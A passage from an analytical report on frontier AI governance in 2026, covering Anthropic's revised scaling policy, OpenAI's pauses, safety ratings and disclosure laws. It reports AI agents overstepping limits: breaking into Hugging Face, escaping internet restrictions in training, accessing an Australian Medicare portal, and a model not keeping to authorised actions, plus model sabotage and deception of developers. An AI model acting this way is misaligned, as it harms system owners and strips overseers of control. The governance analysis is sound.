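Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower commitments. In their current form, they require Anthropic to delay development or release in two situations, both involving what the policy calls highly capable models:

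- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

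People outside the companies worry most about a third situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that case, Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing.

The commitments also take effect late. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automated research. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the test is whether overall AI progress has doubled in speed, not whether researchers have become twice as productive. In July it added that constant progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this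 hard to define. That explanation is believable, but each clarification also settled a doubtful case in favour of continuing.

#### Who approved the change

Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The same procedure applied before version 3.0, so the directors had to approve that version and consult the trustees, who could not veto it. Trustees who disagreed would have had to persuade the directors or use their power to replace some of them.

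Neither the policy's changelog nor Anthropic's version history records how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. The Trust exists to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure, and the pause pledge was the company's best-known promise of that kind. The trustees' advice would have been worth publishing because it would have shown why they supported the change or, if they opposed it, how much their advice counts.

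#### The reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot make the world safe by pausing alone. If it paused and its competitors did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

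GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, identifies a possible advantage of the new system. Risk Reports cover both Anthropic's own contribution to the risk and the overall level, so the company can say publicly that the industry is taking unacceptable risks even while it continues to take part. Under the old policy, it would have had to either stop or conclude that its safeguards were adequate, which gave it a reason to decide that they were.

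The blogger thezvi answered in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone may have joined Anthropic instead of a competitor because of the pledge, and could not easily undo that choice.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post also acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it could not later abandon.

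Anthropic's argument about competition is a strong reason not to pause alone, but a weaker one for changing course in 2026, because Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote the pledge in 2023 and says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The defence in the personal post is accurate but awkward, because if Anthropic could always withdraw the pledge once competition made it hard to keep, the pledge was never worth as much as it seemed. Competition was the main thing likely to make it hard to keep. The same now applies to the narrower commitments that replaced it.

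### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused several times in 2026 after the July break-in at Hugging Face, though nothing as clear-cut as Anthropic's old pledge required it to.

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

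Eleven days later OpenAI went further. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. It had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, on hold and was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios, OpenAI had also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI later said it had started the large run on 28 August.

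OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but the framework did not set that standard. To comply, OpenAI must have set one during those weeks or changed the rule. Either decision would have been up to Altman or his delegate, though the SSC and the board could have objected. An outsider would need to see the standard and the date OpenAI adopted it to judge whether the pause ended because the model had become safe enough or because the company wanted to release it.

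#### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI paused again. The Associated Press described the pause as a halt to training OpenAI's latest models and linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India, relying on OpenAI's own report, instead attributed it to an agent in a training run that had got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

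On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This evidence is relevant under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If a model has dangerous cyber capabilities, OpenAI needs reason to believe that it will not cause severe harm by itself. One argument the framework allows is that the model consistently follows instructions, which is undermined if the model exceeds its authority. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

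#### Who decided?

The public knows roughly what went wrong before each pause and what OpenAI stopped doing, but much less about how the company decided. There appears to be no public record of what the SAG recommended, whether the SSC asked for any of the pauses or for the release to be shelved, or whether anyone argued against these decisions. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would have made each decision unless the SSC or the board intervened.

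Predicting what OpenAI will do next time depends partly on whether the SSC or Altman decided to pause. If the SSC insisted on a pause that Altman opposed, its formal power worked under pressure and would probably work again. If Altman chose to pause, the episode shows only that he was willing to do so in those circumstances, not what would happen if he were unwilling. The committee might also have influenced him without using its power, because an executive who expects a veto may prefer to act first.

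The pauses are still some evidence of good judgement, because holding back a flagship model and the largest planned training run is expensive, particularly for a company that is raising money. But by August, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and the whole industry knew, so continuing as before would also have carried legal, commercial and political risks. A better test would be a danger that only insiders had noticed, where nobody outside would criticise the company for going ahead. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since the problem appeared in internal tests, though that case also followed months of bad publicity.

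### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows that a release can depend on a judgement the company itself finds uncomfortable. Its policy at the time set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

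On 10 February Anthropic said it had determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already made the same point in the system cards for Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards.

Anthropic supplemented that judgement with a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Sabotage means a model secretly undermining the company's work, for example by tampering with safety research or with the training of its successor. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published an external version of the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as its determination.

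This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty. The threshold mattered because crossing it would trigger further analysis, and Anthropic did much of that analysis anyway. It also disclosed a weakness in its evidence that few readers would have discovered. But Anthropic alone decided whether its model had crossed the threshold, even though it had just found this hard to rule out, and a finding that the model had crossed it would have brought the company further obligations.

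Dario Amodei and the responsible scaling officer probably made the determination. The current policy gives them that role, and Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous ones. The version history does not name them or mention any disagreement. Under the current rules, the board and the Trust receive internal criticism of a Risk Report along with the report itself, so a dissenting researcher can expect the trustees to see the objection. Anthropic does not have to publish that criticism, and the public may see only the company's conclusion.

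Two weeks after the determination, version 3.0 replaced the policy that had contained AI R&D-4. The current policy has no threshold for automating entry-level research. The timing looks bad, because Anthropic's models were just reaching that threshold when it was removed. But the new policy keeps the concern about sabotage under a separate heading, which applies to any AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly do irreversible damage. That heading may well cover a model earlier than the old threshold did. The requirements for a model that crosses the threshold have changed more than the threshold itself. Anthropic must now describe the risk and say whether it thinks the benefits justify it, and the same two people decide whether that answer is good enough.

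## Why is it hard for outsiders to judge how well these companies are governed?

Outsiders can usually find out who holds a particular power at a frontier AI developer, but rarely how that person or committee has used it. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, but much of what they withhold would not help a competitor or an attacker. Ratings of the companies provide only some of the missing information, because raters work mainly from what the companies publish. Some of the best evidence about actual decisions has come from a lawsuit.

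### Contracts and minutes that stay private

Delaware corporations must file their charters with the state, where anyone can get a copy, but they can keep most of their contracts private, and important powers often rest on those contracts. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives its Safety and Security Committee an approval right over the company's actions on safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee must approve each release or whether releases go ahead unless it objects. The agreement that governs Anthropic's trustees is also private.

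Companies also keep their deliberations private. No frontier developer publishes the minutes of its board or safety committee, and few companies in any industry do. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it published the new policy and its reasons, but not how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. Outsiders can't tell whether a unanimous approval followed a week of argument or five minutes of it. Directors and trustees probably change more decisions by arguing than by voting, so outsiders miss most of their influence.

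### Powers that nobody has tested

The two known requests for a delay by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee met no resistance, which is a good sign but doesn't show what would happen if Sam Altman refused one. There is no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation has ever removed a director of the company, or that Anthropic's trust has removed one of Anthropic's directors. The clearest test of a strong governance power at any of these companies came in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and three of the four directors who voted for it lost their seats.

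Outsiders can't tell whether the SSC is effective from the fact that it has never vetoed a release. Its power to block releases may deter executives from proposing reckless ones, or the committee may be too timid to block anything. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call an unused and untested power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact", and give the example of Credit Suisse. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

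### Companies choose what to disclose

xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, and more than a year passed before the public noticed. Outside testing doesn't fully solve this problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A company could therefore commission a test, dislike the result and keep it private without breaking its framework.

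Selective disclosure can also penalise more open companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. It revealed that outside testing finished only after its own staff were already using the model widely, and the institute urged it to assess the risks of internal use earlier. Companies that did not disclose this may have done the same or worse, but outsiders could not criticise them for it.

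### Promises that are hard to break

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". If xAI left a dangerous system running, a critic could not show that it had broken this promise, because "may" does not require it to act. Meta commits more firmly to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor already offers an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own is not unique.

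A company can also change a commitment before anyone can hold it to the original. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and in August it published a final framework that omitted those thresholds. They may have been badly chosen, since a high score on a cyber test does not always mean that a model is dangerous. But unless companies publish their reasons for such changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has fixed a flawed threshold or weakened its commitment.

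Vague wording has advantages. Nobody knows exactly what the next generation of models will be able to do, so a precise rule may turn out to be wrong, and a precise promise gives people more grounds to sue. These are good reasons to leave some technical thresholds open, but weaker reasons to leave it unclear who has the final say, since a company can settle that without predicting anything about its models.

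### Which reasons for secrecy hold up?

Developers can appeal to security, competition, legal privilege and the need for frank discussion. Each justifies withholding some kinds of information but not others.

| Reason | What it justifies withholding | What it does not justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Test results that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard | Which committee reviewed the results, and what it decided |
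| Competition | Training methods, unreleased capabilities and launch plans | How many releases a committee delayed last year |
| Legal privilege | Confidential advice from lawyers | Who made a decision, when, and the facts they relied on |
| Candour | Who said what in a meeting | The result of the vote and, after a delay, the main arguments |

Security is the strongest of these reasons, and it applies to governance as well as technology. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing who holds which power also shows where to apply pressure. If one named person can halt a release, investors, rivals and foreign governments know whom to lobby or threaten. However, companies already publish the names of their directors and chief executives, who face the same pressure.

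In American law, legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company that publishes part of a lawyer's report may have to hand over more of it to people who sue it. This may be one reason OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's directors could still have described in their own words what they had learned.

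Some evidence suggests that publicity makes people less frank. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after five years. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement. This is a good argument against publishing transcripts of safety committees, but it gives little reason to withhold votes, since the Federal Reserve announces its votes and names dissenters.

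Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving two audiences different levels of detail. An independent supervisor would read the full record of each important decision, including the evidence and the names of those who objected. The public would learn that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened next. If a company left something out of the public summary, it would say why and for how long. No frontier developer has such a supervisor, but a company could publish the summaries without one.

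### What the ratings measure

#### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public documents and press reports. It also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Reviewers gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades.

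Only one of the four governance indicators concerns a company's structure. The other three concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. To judge a policy's quality, the institute scored 29 features from 0 to 10 and gave a zero to any feature it had no information about. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Google has not published a full policy, so its score depends heavily on its own answers to the survey.

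The reviewers received little evidence about the companies' structure. The institute described Meta as a "for-profit company" without mentioning that Mark Zuckerberg controls the election of its directors. It described Anthropic's trust as originally designed, because Anthropic's prospectus had not yet revealed the founders' 50.1% of votes or the limit on the trust's fourth board seat. The reviewers could not have known either fact when they gave Anthropic the highest governance grade, a B.

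Small changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek a D for governance, and the July 2026 edition gave it an F. Both editions described DeepSeek's structure in the same few words, and the July edition found no reports of retaliation at the company. Some reviewers found too little to evaluate in companies that disclose almost nothing, while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents. DeepSeek's grade may have fallen because of how reviewers treated its lack of disclosure, rather than because of anything it did.

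#### Scores for safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues looked only at the companies' written frameworks. They scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Individual criteria carry different weights, but the four areas they fall into count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

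The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, at 38%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, so the low scores do not mean the standard is out of reach.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, governance, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, governance, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, governance |
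|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- | 12% |
| Meta | D | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | D | F | 16% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | 25% |
| Alibaba | D+ | D- | No framework |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No framework |
| Z.ai | D | F | No framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No framework |

The scores on individual measures are more useful than the totals. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of AI risk, while Anthropic scored 75% because of its responsible scaling officer. Seven scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leaders can overrule that group. Both judgements are fair, because Stelling and colleagues were scoring whether OpenAI has an advisory group and describes it well.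 But a reader who saw only the 90% might think the group has more power than it does.

Counting provisions alone makes the companies look even better governed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists accountability provisions in all twelve companies' frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The same twelve companies had a median governance score of 20%.

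Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the pledge to pause, and Google DeepMind's predates the April 2026 revision of its framework. The two ratings are not fully independent either, because SaferAI supplied evidence and indicators for the AI Safety Index's section on safety frameworks.

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

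For the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities checked whether 13 companies had disclosed each of 100 kinds of information, mostly about how companies build their models and how people use them. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also changed many of the indicators. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. A high score means that researchers and customers can learn a lot about a company's models, but it shows almost nothing about whether the company's board could stop a release.

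#### Publication and conduct

A company can do well in all three ratings by writing things down. Written rules have some value, because people can hold a company to them. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good practices and sparse documents may score too low, and one that breaks its promises may score too high. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them.

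The AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring conduct, through its indicator on how companies have treated people who raised concerns. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. They could do this only because the dispute had become public. The institute cannot check most of what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true.

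### What lawsuits and leaks revealed

*The OpenAI Files* is mainly a collection of material that was already public. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it in June 2025, while OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring. It includes court papers, press reports, open letters and statements by former employees about OpenAI's governance and its leaders' honesty and outside interests. Both groups wanted stronger oversight of OpenAI, so the selection is probably not neutral.

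Collecting scattered facts can still be useful. OpenAI had presented its old profit cap as a way to reserve extraordinary gains for humanity. *The OpenAI Files* drew attention to reports that OpenAI later changed the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years and be about six times as high after ten. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that the size of the cap was "not transparent", so even people who studied OpenAI closely could not say how much the limit was worth.

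Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced evidence that critics could not have obtained by asking. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified about a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's outside directors before they dismissed Sam Altman. In the memo, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he admitted that he had relied on second-hand accounts and had not checked some of them with the people involved.

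The memo supports both sides of the argument over the dismissal. The board had a long list of examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty, but in 2023 it gave staff none, which made it easy to suspect that there were none. However, the weaknesses Sutskever admitted support WilmerHale's criticism that the directors acted without a full inquiry. Employees had to choose between Altman and the board within days, almost two years before Sutskever answered questions about the memo under oath.

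The court also released private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and worried that it would be wrong to do so without Musk. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. The notes are good evidence that the founders doubted the nonprofit form early on, but outsiders can learn little from them about who controls releases today.

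Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, probably gave the most useful testimony about current governance. He testified at the trial that the SSC had twice requested a delay, which appears to be the only public count of how often the committee has intervened. OpenAI does not regularly publish such a figure. The ruling added little, because Musk lost for suing too late.

Lawsuits are an unreliable substitute for disclosure. Lawyers look for documents that help their clients, judges can keep sensitive material sealed, and a settlement can end a case before anyone testifies. Leaks are just as unreliable, although leaked exit agreements did reveal how OpenAI had tried to silence departing staff. There is more public evidence of internal conflict at OpenAI than at any other developer, but this is partly because a wealthy co-founder sued it, and its rivals have not necessarily had fewer conflicts.

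### Can OpenAI pass the "Who Can Say No?" test?

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to judge a company's account of itself without seeing its secrets. They would ask every developer who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead. They would also ask who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI helps build new AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer needs four things:

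- a named person who owns the decision, rather than a committee or a job title
- the date when the arrangement took effect, or will
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or tested while independent observers watched, or an honest statement that neither has happened

An answer must include all of these to count. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not score any company, but OpenAI is a good test case because it has announced the strongest internal power to halt releases. The table applies their first question, who inside the company can say no, to OpenAI's releases.

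| Requirement | Public record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision owner | Altman or someone he designates decides. OpenAI has not said which of them approved its Astra model | Partly met |
| A date | The SSC has overseen safety since September 2024, and the current framework dates from April 2025 | Met |
| A number | The SSC had requested two delays by May 2026. The public does not know how many releases it reviewed or which decisions changed | Partly met |
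| A stop that someone has used or tested | The SSC's two requests, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | Partly met |

On a strict reading, OpenAI fails, because Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a power to request a delay is not enough, and Kolter described requests. This seems a little harsh, since the SSC could have followed those requests with an order. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were real stops, but the public does not know whether anyone except Altman could have imposed them.

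A company with much weaker checks could pass the test more easily. SpaceX could meet all four requirements by saying that Elon Musk makes every important decision about xAI's models, giving the date he took control, reporting that nobody has challenged him, and admitting that nobody has tested a way to stop him. The test therefore shows whether outsiders can check a company's account, but they still have to judge whether the arrangement is good.

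The demand for one named person also fits badly with a committee like the SSC, whose members are supposed to decide together. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to prevent people from hiding behind a committee, but they accept that too much personal exposure can lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. They also expect companies to manipulate the numbers. For example, a committee could record dozens of trivial objections to look vigilant. A high number of stops is also ambiguous, since it could result from strict oversight or from careless work earlier. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt their ideas.

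Even so, OpenAI could meet most of the test with a short annual statement. It would need to disclose who approved each major release, how many releases the SSC reviewed, how many it changed or delayed, and whether anyone overrode the committee. Disclosing this would not teach competitors how to train a model or attackers how to misuse one.

OpenAI could also disclose how long warnings take to reach people who can act on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers there noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but that the company did not understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July, the month the agents broke into Hugging Face.

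## What must companies disclose, and who checks it?

American state laws make large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to officials. Securities law makes listed companies disclose who controls them. Neither requires a company to publish how its board or safety committee reached a decision about a particular model. Outside checks remain mostly voluntary, although Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

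### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

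*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, on Public.Law, requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework covers catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices make sure staff follow the process.

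SB 53 therefore regulates governance only by requiring companies to describe it. A company could comply by writing that its chief executive makes every decision alone. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, Anthropic had to explain why it dropped its pledge to pause, but not how its board reached the decision.

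Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The developer sends summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and the public does not see them.

The words "comply with" turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The duty also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and $1 million is very little to a company whose investors value it at hundreds of billions. The legislature seems to have known that disclosure would not be enough. In its findings, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California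 SB 53* (2025), it acknowledges that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers it, SB 53 and the Illinois law very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with the state and, apparently, give details of their main owners. That would cover more of a company's structure than SB 53 does, although a list of owners would not explain how Anthropic's trust works.

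Illinois's SB 315 requires a framework that covers internal governance and the risks of internal use, according to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). As in California, the company must publish material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a company can meet some of the reporting duties with the system card it already publishes.

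Under the new audit requirement, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the statute has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. According to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results.

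The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. That is partly right, but the auditor checks the company against a framework the company wrote. Suppose OpenAI's framework requires its Safety Advisory Group to review a model before release. An auditor could ask for the report the group received, the date of the review and the group's recommendation. OpenAI would have broken its framework if it released the model before the review, but it would have complied if Sam Altman overruled the group's advice against release, because the framework lets him do so.

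An audit would still be an improvement. An outsider would see records of actual decisions, and executives who expect that are less likely to skip a step. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, which may want to be hired again the next year.

| Law | In force | Time to report an incident | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | $1 million per violation |
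| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Annual | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

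The public can do little to enforce the state laws. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, and in California only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors and certifiers. In the versions debated in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would have had the state recognise private organisations that could certify a developer's precautions. These versions would have improved the supply of auditors but not created demand for them, because neither required frontier developers to be audited.

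### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

Most developers show compliance with the EU AI Act through a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

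The Code goes further into governance than the American laws. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk and for providing internal assurance, and give the people responsible enough resources. Before releasing a model, it must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication would help to reduce the risk. The Code doesn't specify who has the final say if the people responsible for safety disagree with the chief executive.

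### What changes when a company lists its shares

Securities law protects investors, but anyone can read the disclosures it requires. A listed American company must name its directors, executives and large shareholders, describe its board committees and explain how the board oversees risk. These rules already covered Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and in 2026 they began to cover SpaceX and Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, disclosed the limit on its trust's fourth board seat.

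Some events require a new filing within four business days, including a charter amendment not already disclosed in a proxy statement, the result of a shareholder vote, and a director's departure. If Anthropic's trust removed a director, the public would learn of the removal within a week but might not learn the reason.

The rules require disclosure of a boardroom disagreement in one case. If a director of Anthropic resigned because she thought the company was about to release a dangerous model, and an executive knew that this was her reason, Anthropic would have to describe the disagreement and publish any letter she had written about it. It would not have to publish anything if she lost the vote and stayed on the board. The rule also would not apply to a trustee who resigned for the same reason, because trustees are not directors.

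Listed companies do not have to publish minutes, directors' votes or a safety committee's advice, or disclose everything an investor might want to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence is not fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, though a statement that misleads by leaving something out can be. A company that publicly praises its safety committee therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that never mentions it.

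Most of these duties apply only to information that matters to investors. A company might not have to disclose a near miss that cost it nothing, even if the incident revealed a serious danger to the public.

OpenAI is still private, so it avoids nearly all of this. But its restructuring agreements require it to publish an annual report on progress toward its mission, as Not For Private Gain points out.

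### Did OpenAI have to tell Australia about the Medicare portal?

In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not immediately tell the Australian government when it found out. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards that year, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

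Even a delay of months would probably not have broken any of the laws described above. SB 53 was in force, but unauthorised access to a website is not in itself a "critical safety incident". Most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that its agent did not meet all these conditions. If it did, OpenAI had 15 days to tell California's emergency office. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell Australia.

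The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the reports they require also go to state officials. The EU's Code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, but the report goes to the AI Office, and the Code probably does not cover an intrusion in Australia. American securities rules on cyber incidents mainly concern attacks on a listed company's own systems, and OpenAI is not listed.

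Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to give notice of a serious breach. Here that was the government, which could not report a breach it did not know about. Legislators wrote such rules with hackers in mind, who would not report themselves. They did not expect the intruder to be a company that could report the breach and might discover it before the victim did.

A short rule would close the gap. If a developer learns that its system has entered someone else's computers without permission, it would have to tell the owner within a few days. The owner needs the warning most, to fix the vulnerability and find out what the agent copied. On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework in which it said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which is a sensible policy, but one that OpenAI can change.

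#### California's lawsuit

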